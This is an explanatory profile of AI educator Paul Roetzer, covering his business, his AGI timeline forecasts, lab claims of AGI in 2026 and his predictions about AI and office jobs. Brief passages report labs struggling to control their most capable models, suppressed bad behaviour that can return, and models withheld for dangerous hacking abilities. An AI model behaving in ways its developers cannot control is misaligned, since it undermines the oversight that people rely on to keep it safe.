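# Paul Roetzer on AGI timelines and AI's impact on jobs

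## Roetzer's career, book and AI education business

Paul Roetzer is an American marketing entrepreneur, author and podcast host who teaches business people about artificial intelligence. He founded and runs SmarterX, an AI research and education company, and its older sister brand, the Marketing AI Institute. He also hosts *The Artificial Intelligence Show* with Mike Kaput. He tells his audience, mainly marketers, managers and business owners, that AI may soon match people at most mental work, that this will disrupt office jobs, and that very few companies are preparing.

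Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people, though definitions differ. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions toward a goal, with varying degrees of human supervision. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Roetzer's audience consists mostly of knowledge workers, people whose job is mainly handling information. He counts anyone who uses a computer to do their job as a knowledge worker. In December 2025, he told listeners of SmarterX's *AI Answers* that this describes roughly 100 million of the 136 million full-time jobs in the United States.

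### From marketing agency to AI education

Roetzer earned a journalism degree at Ohio University and spent seven years at a traditional public relations and marketing firm, according to Ready North's agency biography, *Paul Roetzer*. In November 2005, aged 27, he started his own agency, PR 20/20, in a spare bedroom in Cleveland with a $25,000 loan. In *I Sold PR 20/20, but That's Just the Start of the Story*, Roetzer (2021) writes that he planned to sell standardized services at prices tied to value. In 2007 the agency became the first to join the partner program of HubSpot, a marketing software company. Over 16 years he advised more than 400 clients, according to Marketing AI Institute's *Accelerate AI Literacy and Transformation*.

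His interest in AI dates from February 2011, when IBM's question-answering computer Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. Ohio Today's *More Human* (2020) recounts that he was then finishing his first book, on running a marketing agency. He wondered whether a system like Watson could plan and run client campaigns better than his staff did. His second book, in 2014, sketched a "marketing intelligence engine" that would do so. In a 2025 podcast episode from the Marketing AI Institute, he recalled that almost nobody outside the field was discussing AI in those years, and that he spent much of his time deciphering what researchers meant. His work still consists mostly of reading and listening to the people who build AI and explaining what they say in terms a marketing director can use.

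The Institute began in 2016 as a blog and newsletter inside the agency. Roetzer made it a separate company in January 2019 and launched its conference, MAICON, the same year. On August 31, 2021, he sold PR 20/20 to Blue Cypress, a family of companies that also led a $1 million seed investment in the Institute. He wrote that year that the sale let him provide for his family and gave the agency money to grow, and that he would continue to lead both businesses. Smart Business Dealmakers also reported that he would stay as the agency's chief executive. In the 2025 episode, he said that he had read *Genius Makers*, Cade Metz's history of the researchers behind modern AI, and decided on a walk during a family vacation to sell the agency and work only on AI. The two accounts are compatible, but in the second he left out that he kept the agency job after the sale.

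SmarterX extends the same work beyond marketing. Its pages differ on how and when it began: as a consulting arm of the Institute in 2022, a sister company in 2023, or a separate firm in 2024. By late 2026 it had become the parent of the Institute, the podcast and the online school, according to its home page, *Accelerate AI Literacy and Transformation*.

### The 2022 book

Roetzer and Kaput published *Marketing Artificial Intelligence* on June 28, 2022. Roetzer had tried to write it in 2018 but gave up because he found too few credible vendors and hardly any brands using the technology. He wrote the opening and closing chapters of the finished book, and Kaput wrote most of the ten in between. Each of those ten covers one marketing discipline, such as advertising, email or sales, and lists tools for it.

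The book's argument was modest compared with what Roetzer says now. Michael Diamond, who teaches marketing at New York University, reviewed the book warmly and said it rests on the idea that "the future is marketer plus machine." Diamond (2023) summarizes the book as arguing that skill in using AI to engage customers would become one of the strongest marks of a company's competitive advantage, and that companies could begin without a giant project. His one caution was that AI approaching human sentience would bring ethical risks to companies' reputations.

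The book's best-known device, the Marketer-to-Machine Scale, is based on the levels carmakers use for self-driving. At level 0 a person does everything, such as picking an email's recipients, writing its subject line and setting its send time. At levels 1 and 2 the software suggests or personalizes some of this. Going through the book's chapters in Marketing AI Institute's *Marketing Artificial Intelligence Book* (2022), Roetzer said that level 3 was possible only after a great deal of training and that level 4 did not exist.

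Roetzer and Kaput were early, though not prophetic, about machines that write. They treated language generation as a working commercial technology and recommended products such as Jasper and Copy.ai, which could turn a blog post's address into advertisements or social media posts. Roetzer also gave part of a chapter to whether machines can be creative. Just before publication, he recalled concluding that they can, but not in the way people are, since a program can draw a dog without having known one or felt anything about it. He added that this hardly mattered in practice, because software that produces creative work or convinces people it is conscious affects people either way. He pointed to the Google researcher who had just been put on leave after arguing that the company's language model was sentient.

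OpenAI released ChatGPT five months later. Roetzer has since said that he knew the labs were making progress on language but did not know that ChatGPT was about to be released. Marketing AI Institute's *[New Book Launch] Marketing Artificial Intelligence*, the publisher's pitch for the book, said that AI marketing tools "may never achieve the sci-fi vision of self-running, self-improving autonomous systems," though "a little bit of AI can go a long way." By June 2026 Roetzer was writing for SmarterX's *The State of AI for Business* (2026) site about Anthropic's work on AI that improves itself.

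### The podcast

The show was still called *The Marketing AI Show* when he and Kaput used its nineteenth episode to promote the book. It later dropped "Marketing" from the name as the company moved to a general business audience. The main edition comes out on Tuesdays and runs about 80 to 90 minutes. The hosts usually begin with the results of a listener poll, spend about 15 minutes on each of a few large stories, then quickly cover the rest of the week's news. Kaput is the company's chief content officer and, like Roetzer, a journalist by training. In the episode on the book, he mostly introduces topics and asks questions while Roetzer explains, but he also gives his own opinions, which are easy to mistake for Roetzer's when reading quickly. Software produces the published transcripts and nobody edits them, so names are garbled and quotations are not always exact.

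Other formats now accompany the weekly edition. In *AI Answers*, Cathy McPhillips, SmarterX's chief marketing officer, asks Roetzer audience questions he hasn't seen beforehand. There are also company interviews, quarterly briefings, and a series on the road to AGI that grew out of his AI Timeline, a stage-by-stage forecast he first drafted in March 2024.

The company counted more than 400,000 downloads in 2024 and projected more than two million for 2026. Extra episodes explain only a little of the growth, since the show released about 55 in the year after March 2024 and about 70 in the year to December 1, 2026. On that date, SmarterX's *The Artificial Intelligence Show* page listed episode 255.

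### The AI literacy campaign

On January 24, 2025, Roetzer launched the AI Literacy Project, which gathered his free and paid teaching under one name. "We have an AI literacy problem," he wrote in the announcement, *Accelerating AI Literacy for All* (Roetzer, 2025). By AI literacy he means knowing what AI can do and how to use it at work. The announcement also set out principles, among them that companies should use AI's efficiency gains to move people into new work and growth instead of cutting jobs to raise profits. He wrote that the race to build stronger systems is already changing industries and work, whether or not anyone achieves AGI.

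The free part includes newsletters, an online community, tools such as JobsGPT (which looks at how AI affects the tasks in a job) and two monthly classes. *Intro to AI* has run since fall 2021, and *Scaling AI* is for leaders. In the classes, Roetzer talks for 30 to 40 minutes and then takes questions. He put the total at more than 60,000 people in a May 2026 episode of SmarterX's *AI Answers*, but the episode's written introduction gives 50,000.

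The paid part of the business is AI Academy, an online school that opened in 2020 and relaunched in August 2025. An individual membership costs $999 a year, and businesses pay $299 to $399 per person, depending on how many licenses they buy. The courses became cheaper in 2025 because the membership now includes two certificate series that had sold separately for a total of $1,498. The business also runs a live conference, MAICON. The Marketing AI Institute said over 1,500 people attended the October 2025 conference in Cleveland.

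### The surveys

Since 2021 the company has also published a yearly survey. The early editions, the *State of Marketing AI* reports, covered only marketers. The sixth, SmarterX's *2026 State of AI for Business Report* (2026), covered every business function. The survey ran from February to April 2026, and 2,109 people answered at least part of it. About 28% were chief executives, presidents or founders, 32% worked in marketing, 47% worked in organizations with fewer than 50 employees, and about 82% lived in the United States.

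| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Has built AI into their own work, or redesigned the work around it | 43% | 53% |
| Employer offers AI training | 32% | 46% |
| Employer has policies on generative AI | about 38% | 48% |
| Names lack of education and training as a barrier | 62% | 38% |
| Expects AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates (marketers only) | 53% | 70% |

The fourth row fell partly because respondents could select every barrier that applied in 2025 but only three in 2026. The jump in the last row is more reliable because it compares marketers with marketers, and it was the largest in a three-year trend. Among all respondents in 2026, 71% expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates over the next three years, while 13% expected it to create more than it eliminates. Yet only 20% were somewhat or very concerned about their own job. Roetzer emphasizes this gap in his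 letter at the front of the report.

He puts as much emphasis on the gap between people and their employers. Only 25% of respondents said their organization had reached the scaling stage with AI, while 47% placed it at the pilot stage. Some 29% reported an AI roadmap, and just 13% reported all four elements that SmarterX considers foundational: a roadmap, an AI council, a generative AI policy and an ethics policy. Roetzer calls this a failure of leadership, but company size may explain part of it. A quarter of respondents came from firms with at most $1 million in revenue, which would often have little use for a standing AI council. Only 19% of that group had one, compared with 64% at firms with revenue above $1 billion. Roadmaps are better evidence for his view, since even among the largest firms only 40% had one.

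The survey's larger weakness is its sample. SmarterX promoted it mainly through its own website, newsletter, podcast and webinars, and offered respondents the chance to win an academy membership, as Roetzer and Kaput told listeners of *The Artificial Intelligence Show*. The report acknowledges that such people probably understand and use AI more than business at large, so its adoption figures are likely too high for the economy as a whole. It is harder to tell which way the sample skews the answers about jobs. Many respondents follow a show that regularly warns of job losses, so their agreement is weak independent support for the warning. The report nonetheless describes the results as what "the workforce" believes, although they are informative mainly about AI-minded, mostly American professionals, many of them senior.

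### Commercial interests

Roetzer sells the training he recommends. In November 2025, he was asked on SmarterX's *AI Answers* how much it matters that every employee learn the basics of AI. He acknowledged that he came to the question from "quite a biased perspective," then called it the most fundamental thing a company can do. He added that people who refuse to learn should not be in the company in one to two years.

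Google Cloud has sponsored much of the *AI Answers* series and the free classes, and it works with SmarterX on guides and an industry council. Google also owns Google DeepMind, one of the frontier labs whose claims Roetzer evaluates for his audience. The weekly news episodes of February and early March 2026 mostly carried ads for SmarterX's own products and research.

None of this makes his views insincere. He was writing about AI in 2014, when there was little to sell, and some of what he says under sponsorship does little to promote the sponsor. In a Google-funded episode in December 2025, he said anyone who denies AI will reduce workforces is wrong. He also praised a new Google tool for building agents and said it now worked for him, though he had earlier complained on the podcast that it did not.

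Roetzer's financial interest matters most for his claims about how urgently companies must act and what they should do, because managers who feel behind are likely customers. His own survey gives some reason for caution about training as the remedy. Lack of education and training was the most common barrier overall, but it came third, at 24%, among respondents whose organizations had already scaled AI. In that group, lack of time, which a course would worsen, came first at 42%.

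## When Roetzer expects AGI, and why

Roetzer expects AGI to arrive between 2026 and 2030. His forecast began with a remark by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In October 2023, Adam Brotman, a former chief digital officer of Starbucks, and Andy Sack, a former adviser to Microsoft's chief executive, interviewed Altman for their book *AI First*. Altman defined AGI as AI that could make new scientific breakthroughs on its own. For marketers, he said, it would mean that AI handles 95% of what they now use agencies, strategists and creative professionals for, almost instantly and at almost no cost. He guessed that this was about five years away, perhaps slightly more.

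Roetzer shared the remark on his podcast in early March 2024. Nobody had reported it before, and it spread quickly. Some listeners feared that AGI would take everyone's job within a few years. The next Monday, on a flight to Miami, he drafted what he called an "incomplete" AI timeline and talked Kaput through it on the show that day. He told listeners that he disliked making predictions and had no inside knowledge of the labs. He also doubted that the labs themselves knew what their models would do 18 to 24 months later.

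### The AI Timeline

Roetzer presented the second version of his timeline in March 2025, in the first episode of Marketing AI Institute's series on the road to AGI. Each week he collects about 40 articles, interviews, papers and posts for the podcast, and he files those that concern AGI in what he calls an AGI journal. To revise the timeline, he rereads the past year's entries and pieces together what the labs are working on and what they expect next. He does not calculate the dates from a trend, and he says they could be off by a couple of years.

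The first stage, advances in large language models, carried over from the 2024 version and ran through 2025. Roetzer expected better reasoning, memory, planning and accuracy. He also said the best models were becoming interchangeable. A lead that once lasted 12 to 18 months now lasted three to six, so private data, good products and access to customers would matter more. Gains from the original scaling laws, under which models improve as developers add data, chips and training time, had slowed in late 2024. But a second pattern had appeared, in which models give better answers when they use more computing time to reason before responding.

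Roetzer forecast that 2025 to 2026 would bring an explosion of multimodal AI, meaning single models that handle text, images, video, audio and code. He expected AI-generated pictures and voices to become indistinguishable from real ones, and thought society wasn't ready for that.

He was more cautious about agents, which he expected between 2025 and 2027. He complained that software companies were selling them as far more independent than they were, and compared them to a Tesla whose "full self-driving" still needs a driver. He thought the first useful ones would do narrow jobs such as research and take a lot of human work to set up. Companies would adopt them slowly, partly because an agent that operates an employee's computer can see everything on the screen. Agents able to do almost any office task would come later.

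Roetzer placed robotics next, in 2026 to 2030. He expected humanoid robots to fill narrow commercial roles first and to work in many industries by about 2028 to 2030. He thought others were exaggerating how soon robots would affect daily life.

The last stage was AGI, which Roetzer expected in 2027 to 2030. The 2024 version had put it at 2028. He moved it up because of the new reasoning models, the first agents that could use a computer, and the growing confidence of lab leaders. For him, the sign that AGI had arrived would be AI doing new science, such as developing hypotheses, drugs and solutions to mathematical problems that were not in its training data. He expected this stage to bring largely autonomous businesses run by groups of agents, and to make widespread job displacement much more likely.

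Roetzer also said progress could speed up with more efficient algorithms, cheaper computing, more chips and electricity, government money, or another scaling law. It could slow if chips or power ran short, if companies got little value from AI, or if a disaster turned people against it. He thought copyright suits and regulation had become less likely obstacles under the Trump administration. He ranked two other possible obstacles high: a public revolt and a lab halting work on a model it could not control.

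### Definitions of AGI

Roetzer defines AGI as an AI system "generally capable of outperforming the average human at most cognitive tasks." He chose the average human because most businesses depend on average work. He argues that managers should ask when a single model can match their company's average employees across marketing, finance, legal and other departments, since that would already upend the business.

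Others define AGI differently. In OpenAI's charter, it means highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while Elon Musk has described it as smarter than the smartest human. *Levels of AGI*, a 2024 paper from Google DeepMind, uses a scale instead of a single threshold. Its "competent" level means matching at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of tasks. "Expert" means at least the 90th percentile, "virtuoso" at least the 99th, and "superhuman" means outperforming everyone.

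Roetzer treats "competent" as roughly his own definition, but his sets a lower bar. A model could draft contracts better than the average person while falling well short of the median lawyer, and a company deciding whether to rely on AI for legal work needs the higher standard. Under Roetzer's definition, AGI could therefore arrive well before AI can do the work of a typical professional.

### The argument from a 20 to 30% chance

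Roetzer said in March 2025 that companies and economists should be planning for AGI even if the chance of it arriving by the end of the decade were only 20 to 30%. He believed the probability was strong. He suggested that companies form an "AGI Horizons" team, a small group of employees and outside advisers who track progress toward AGI, sketch possible futures and assess the threats and opportunities.

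As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose such a team costs $50,000, AGI by 2030 would cost an unprepared company $2 million, and planning would prevent a quarter of that loss, or $500,000. If the chance of AGI by 2030 is 20%, planning saves an average of $100,000 (0.20 × $500,000), twice its cost. At 30% it saves $150,000, and at 10% the company breaks even.

Planning is therefore worth its cost whether the chance of AGI is 15% or 90%, so a manager can accept the argument without accepting any particular date. But the argument depends on planning being useful. If the team prevented only a twentieth of the loss, or $100,000, its expected saving at a 30% chance would be $30,000, less than it cost. Roetzer read his listeners a passage in which the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein admitted that it isn't clear what preparing would involve. The argument is also stronger for cheap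 steps. A $500,000 reorganization with the same benefit as the team would break even only if AGI were certain.

If a 25% chance is spread evenly over five years, the chance is 5% each year. A company that waits a year to start the work loses $25,000 of expected protection, but it can then plan with another year's knowledge. Roetzer argues for starting now because companies adapt slowly. He noted that more than two years after ChatGPT appeared, some still had not worked out what to do with it.

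### Objections to his dates

A forecast based on lab leaders' statements reflects their incentives, and short timelines help a lab raise money and recruit. One of Roetzer's own examples is Safe Superintelligence, former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever's company. Investors valued it at $30 billion in early 2025, even though it plans to sell nothing until it builds superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

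Roetzer discounts some of these statements, particularly Musk's, but he is impressed by how closely the labs agree. Their researchers change employers often, go to the same parties in San Francisco and see the same results. He concluded that either they are all wrong or AGI is coming very fast. But people with so much in common may share the same mistaken assumption, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. They could also be right that AGI is coming but wrong about how soon. In an April 2026 episode from SmarterX, Roetzer acknowledged that leading researchers disagree about what AGI is and whether language models lead to it. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks AI will need world models, systems that learn how the physical world behaves.

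The best-known public forecast of the period also moved later within a year. In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might automate its own research and become superhuman during 2027. By late that year, Daniel Kokotajlo expected AGI around 2030, and his co-author Eli Lifland confirmed that the group's median had moved back roughly three years, according to Marketing AI Institute's *Moving Back the Timeline for AGI. Here’s Why*. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI forecasts, took this as vindication. He had said from the start that the scenario would not happen by 2027, and he regretted that the United States had built policy around it.

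Part of the apparent retreat was a misunderstanding. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and his co-authors explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The median can fall after the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. But the median also did slip by three years.

Roetzer replied that the revision showed how uncertain everyone is, and that AGI timelines should be ranges. His own was now 2026 to 2030, a five-year range that is hard to get wrong. Its start had moved a year earlier since March, while the AI 2027 group's dates had moved later. He added that if all development stopped that day, existing models would still change everything. That is a reasonable answer to a manager who sees 2030 as a reason to relax, but it doesn't support his dates.

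### How forecasts moved in 2026

The AI 2027 group reversed direction within months. Its members track several milestones short of AGI. One is an automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading lab would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. Another is a superhuman AI researcher, which a lab would choose on its own over the world's best human researchers working without AI.

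| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 the most likely year, medians later |
| Late 2025 | AGI | Around 2030 (Kokotajlo) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Median of mid-2028, previously late 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 (the whole group) |
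| November 2026 | AI at least equal to top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35 to 65% chance by the end of 2027 |

The evidence was mixed early in 2026. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Kokotajlo's estimate for the arrival of the automated coder still moved more than a year earlier in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that by August the dates had again moved earlier, but only slightly.

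The large change came in November, after METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI, studied Anthropic from the inside. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically (1.3 to 3 times was plausible), and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speedup. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the 2027 scenario. Their new forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development.

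Others have also revised their forecasts. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) cites experts who say superintelligence could arrive as early as 2027. According to *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had been skeptical of very fast progress, now expects it by 2030. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He warns against plans that only work if everything happens that year, as well as plans that assume it won't.

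Outsiders made the estimate in the METR study, which partly answers the complaint that short timelines come only from people selling AI. But the study concerns AI research at one company. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that an AI could be excellent at improving AI and still lack the data to master other fields. He also thinks more computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration. His first objection matters most for Roetzer's audience, who work almost entirely in those other fields.

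### Has a lab claimed AGI?

In March 2025, Roetzer said a lab would more likely than not claim AGI within one to two years, whether or not the claim was true. He had just read aloud and fully endorsed a column in which Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* expected such a claim in 2026 or 2027.

By August 31, 2026, Roetzer was "very, very confident" that AGI would come that year, he told listeners in SmarterX's episode 235. He had been reading journalist Alex Heath's account of a private OpenAI preview for important customers, where Altman guessed that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system that would make him say, "okay, fine, it's an AGI." Roetzer said that unless OpenAI changed the definition in its charter, the company was telling customers it would meet that definition in 2026. Altman's wording was looser than Roetzer's summary, and he was speaking to people he hoped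 would buy the product.

Three days later, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra itself qualified, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept." He added that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, referring to OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term.

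Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had already said "We've achieved AGI" in March, as Fortune's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (2026) reported. He said much the same after Astra's release. Nvidia mainly sells chips to the labs, so his remarks don't settle a forecast about labs. Neither man offered a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It cites Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts an AI in unfamiliar environments without instructions, so it must work out the goal itself. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps.

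Roetzer's forecast was right on an ordinary reading, since the president of a leading lab said publicly that the lab had reached AGI. For anyone who requires a formal company declaration, the forecast is still open. Predicting that a lab would claim AGI was also much safer than predicting AGI itself, especially by August, when Altman had all but announced the claim.

In August, Roetzer said that labs would reach AGI and people would go back to work the next day as if nothing had happened, and that the effects on companies would come gradually. He also said that progress was probably faster than he had assumed. On October 15, Roetzer and Kaput released his live question session from the MAICON conference, with AGI listed as the first topic. In November, their show covered METR's study and the AI 2027 group's new dates.

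### New science

AI showed Roetzer's own sign of AGI early, at least in mathematics. In May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model settled a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946, with an answer that no training data could have contained. The problem asks how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had believed for nearly 80 years that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible, but the model found an infinite family of better ones, as the news roundup *Qwen3.7-Max, China’s latest top model* reported.

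Larger results followed in the autumn. On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The problem concerns the equations that describe how fluids move, which scientists use to model phenomena such as hurricanes. Credit for the solution is disputed. *OpenAI says it cracked one of math's grand challenges* (Kahn, 2026) describes mathematicians' questions about how the company did it. Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The dispute affects how much of the idea can be credited to the AI, but not whether the proof is correct. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Roetzer and Kaput discussed on December 1.

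These discoveries came in 2026, before the 2027 to 2030 window in his March 2025 timeline. They satisfy the mathematical part of his test and much of what Altman described to Brotman and Sack in 2023. They are weak evidence that AI meets Roetzer's formal definition, because proving theorems is unlike most office work. A computer can check every line of a proof, while a marketing manager deals with vague instructions, missing information and colleagues who change their minds. Wiblin (2026), who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, reviewed the evidence in July 2026 and listed the gap between clean and messy tasks among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. He found that models still struggled with complex real-world tasks, including in trials where AI managers ran an actual café and shop. Roetzer's test and his definition can therefore lead to different conclusions, and the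 definition is the one that matters to an employer.

### A model too dangerous to release

Roetzer also predicted in March 2025 that within two years a lab would train a model and decide it was too dangerous to release. He added "if we hear about it," which makes the forecast hard to prove wrong.

Events in 2026 came close to this. In April, Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model, which was unusually good at finding security flaws, to selected organizations working on cyber defense. That summer, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra after determining that the model could reach the "critical" level of its cybersecurity scale. A model at that level may be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. OpenAI then released Astra to a limited group first, promised it to paying customers within days, and kept the model's strongest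 hacking abilities for trusted testers.

Both labs judged a model too dangerous to release in full to everyone, which is the substance of what Roetzer predicted. His words suggested a model would be withheld entirely, and neither lab did that. His prediction runs until March 2027. In an August episode from SmarterX, he said the labs were struggling to control their most powerful models, and even when they succeed, they only suppress the bad behavior, which can return.

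## What Roetzer expects AI to do to jobs

Roetzer expects AI to eliminate millions of jobs before the economy creates enough new ones to replace them, though he thinks AI will eventually be good for the economy. In a March 2026 episode from SmarterX, he said underemployment worried him more than unemployment, giving the example of a graduate with a double major in economics and marketing who ends up working in a store. His view of the outcome has changed little since 2023, but he now expects it to take longer.

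### From two years to a "slope"

In April 2023, Roetzer put the chance of significant near-term job loss above 50%. The headline of his article, Marketing AI Institute's *How AI Could Impact Millions of Knowledge Workers*, gave a period of one to two years. He estimated that existing tools could cut the time needed for writing, design, coding and planning by at least 20 to 30%, and he expected companies to use much of that saving to shrink their payrolls. He was especially worried about private equity-owned businesses, which employed almost 12 million Americans. He cited a study of almost 10,000 buyouts between 1980 and 2013, which found that employment fell 13% when a private equity firm took over a public company. He wrote that AI might be the best cost-cutting tool these firms had ever had.

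He also listed what could prevent the losses. He thought it unlikely that new jobs would appear in time or that companies would retrain people quickly enough. He gave a medium probability to companies adopting AI much more slowly than the technology allowed.

By March 2025 he was more cautious about the short term. He told Marketing AI Institute's listeners that AI would cause layoffs in some industries that year, but not widespread ones, and that the media would exaggerate them. He also believed technology companies were already cutting jobs because of AI while giving other reasons, and would probably admit it by the end of the year.

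In August 2026, he told listeners of SmarterX's weekly show that the change would look "way more like a slope than a cliff." He had spent the previous month or two meeting the people in charge of AI at large companies. Most of their employees were still learning to use AI as an assistant, and few outside software development had done much with agents. He was relieved, because slow companies give everyone else time to prepare. In 2023 he had listed slow adoption as a possible obstacle, and it was now his main expectation.

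The 2023 forecast was wrong if "significant" meant losses visible across the economy, since unemployment was still 4.3% in May 2026. Roetzer correctly predicted in 2025 that layoffs would not be widespread. His claim about hidden AI layoffs is much harder to check, because companies can also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

### How agents would do the work

In the August episode, Roetzer improvised an example about launching his own 2027 conference. A manager gives the goal to the most capable model the company can buy. The model writes the campaign plan, decides which agents the plan needs and builds them. One agent might write the emails, another the answers for customer service, and others the sales sheets and sponsorship material. The agents work in a restricted environment and cannot send anything without approval. The expensive model reviews the results at the end, and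 a person supervises it.

The model now builds the agents, so people don't have to do the setup work Roetzer had described in 2025. He guessed that OpenAI and Anthropic already worked this way internally and that other companies could within six to 12 months.

Roetzer expects junior employees to lose the most work. In March, he estimated that AI would automate about 90% of an entry-level employee's work, while about 95% of his own use of AI as a chief executive helped him think or do more. He described a senior manager who has AI draft an entire product launch, then hands it to the marketing team to check and finish. He said he was still trying to work out how companies that work this way could create entry-level jobs at scale. Companies will need an answer for their own sake, because today's junior staff would later have the experience to supervise AI agents.

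Supervision could also take longer than his example implies. A manager who has to check a dozen agents' work line by line saves little time. Roetzer himself pointed to Klarna, a payments company that planned to leave customer service to AI agents and stop hiring, then started hiring again. He expects many companies to automate too much and then pull back.

### JobsGPT and exposure

Roetzer built JobsGPT to help people apply this kind of forecast to their own work. A user opens it inside ChatGPT and enters a job title or job description, and the tool splits the job into tasks. It then rates each task's exposure, meaning whether AI could reduce the time the task takes while matching or beating the quality of an average skilled professional's work. It also estimates the time saved and explains its reasoning. The user can ask it to divide a task further or download the results.

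The scale has 11 levels, which SmarterX publishes in full:

- E0 means no exposure, usually because the task depends on dealing with people.
- E1 needs only a language model, and E2 needs software built on one, such as a program that can read customer records.
- E3, E4 and E5 add images, video and audio.
- E6 adds advanced reasoning, and E7 adds the ability to persuade.
- E8 adds agents that can operate a computer or phone as a person would.
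- E9 adds devices that see the physical world, and E10 adds humanoid robots.

The number after the E stands for the capability AI needs before it can help with a task, so a higher number does not mean a greater threat. An E1 task is exposed sooner than an E8 task.

Roetzer adapted the scale from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. They counted a task as exposed only if a language model could cut the time it took by at least half. His definition has no such minimum, so it counts more tasks. He added the later levels because the "number one flaw" he sees in businesses and economists, he told Marketing AI Institute, is planning around what AI can do today. The published instructions describe models from 2024, and some capabilities they treated as future ones, including agents that use a computer, now exist.

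The ratings are a language model's estimates, and nobody has timed the tasks. JobsGPT can also suggest new jobs that might emerge in a field. Roetzer describes these suggestions as AI's best guess and a starting point for planning.

The table applies the scale to a marketing manager's 40-hour week. The hours and savings are invented for illustration.

| Task | Level | Hours | Time saved | Hours saved |
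|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting emails and ads | E1 | 8 | 50% | 4 |
| Summarizing customer records | E2 | 6 | 50% | 3 |
| Making images for ads | E3 | 4 | 50% | 2 |
| Planning budgets and interpreting results | E6 | 8 | 25% | 2 |
| Setting up campaigns in marketing software | E8 | 6 | 50% | 3 |
| Coaching staff and settling disagreements | E0 | 8 | 0% | 0 |

A chatbot alone saves this manager four hours (10% of the week). With every capability in the table, the saving rises to 14 hours (35%). Although 32 of the 40 hours (80%) are exposed, this does not mean that 80% of marketing managers are about to lose their jobs.

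Even with a 35% time saving, the number of jobs lost depends on how much marketing the company wants. Ten such managers could do their current work in 260 hours a week instead of 400, which is the work of six and a half full-time people. The company would need about seven people if it wanted 10% more marketing, and all ten if it wanted 54% more.

AI's effect on pay depends on whether it takes over the parts of a job that require expertise. Course slides from MIT (2026) criticize economists for habitually equating exposure to AI with job loss and overlooking expertise. They compare crossing guards, who earn a median of $36,370 a year, with air traffic controllers, who earn $137,380. Both prevent collisions, but few people can do the controller's job. If AI took over a marketing manager's drafting and left the difficult judgments, the remaining work could become more valuable. If it took over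 the judgments, more people could do the job and pay could fall.

The job site Indeed ranked marketing fourth among occupations for exposure to generative AI and expected 69% of marketing skills to shift toward a mix of human and AI work, according to Search Engine Journal's *Marketing Is 4th Most Exposed To GenAI, Indeed Study Finds*. Indeed also said the effect would depend on how companies adopt AI and retrain people.

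### The case that work will grow

Within one week in May 2026, several well-known commentators argued that fears of mass job loss were overblown. Kaput summarized their arguments on SmarterX's show. David George of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said the fears rest on the lump-of-labor fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work. Farming fell from a third of American employment in the early 20th century to about 2%, while output tripled and workers moved into new industries. The journalist Derek Thompson argued that people's desires, especially for status, are unlimited, so new kinds of work will keep appearing. Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher and educator, observed that companies were still hiring plenty of software engineers, although AI coding tools affect that job more than any other.

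Roetzer replied that these examples come from fast-growing businesses, and that a company growing 40 to 60% a year will hire whether or not it uses AI. He said a company growing less than 10% a year will need fewer people if it applies AI properly. He added that flat headcount was the best case at the companies he talked to, and that owners would push for more revenue per employee.

The marketing team above shows why he could be right, because it loses three of its ten people even with 10% more work. But he treats the growth in work as a given, while his opponents mainly argue that AI will change it. If campaigns become much cheaper to produce, companies may run many more of them, and small businesses that never hired a marketer may start hiring one.

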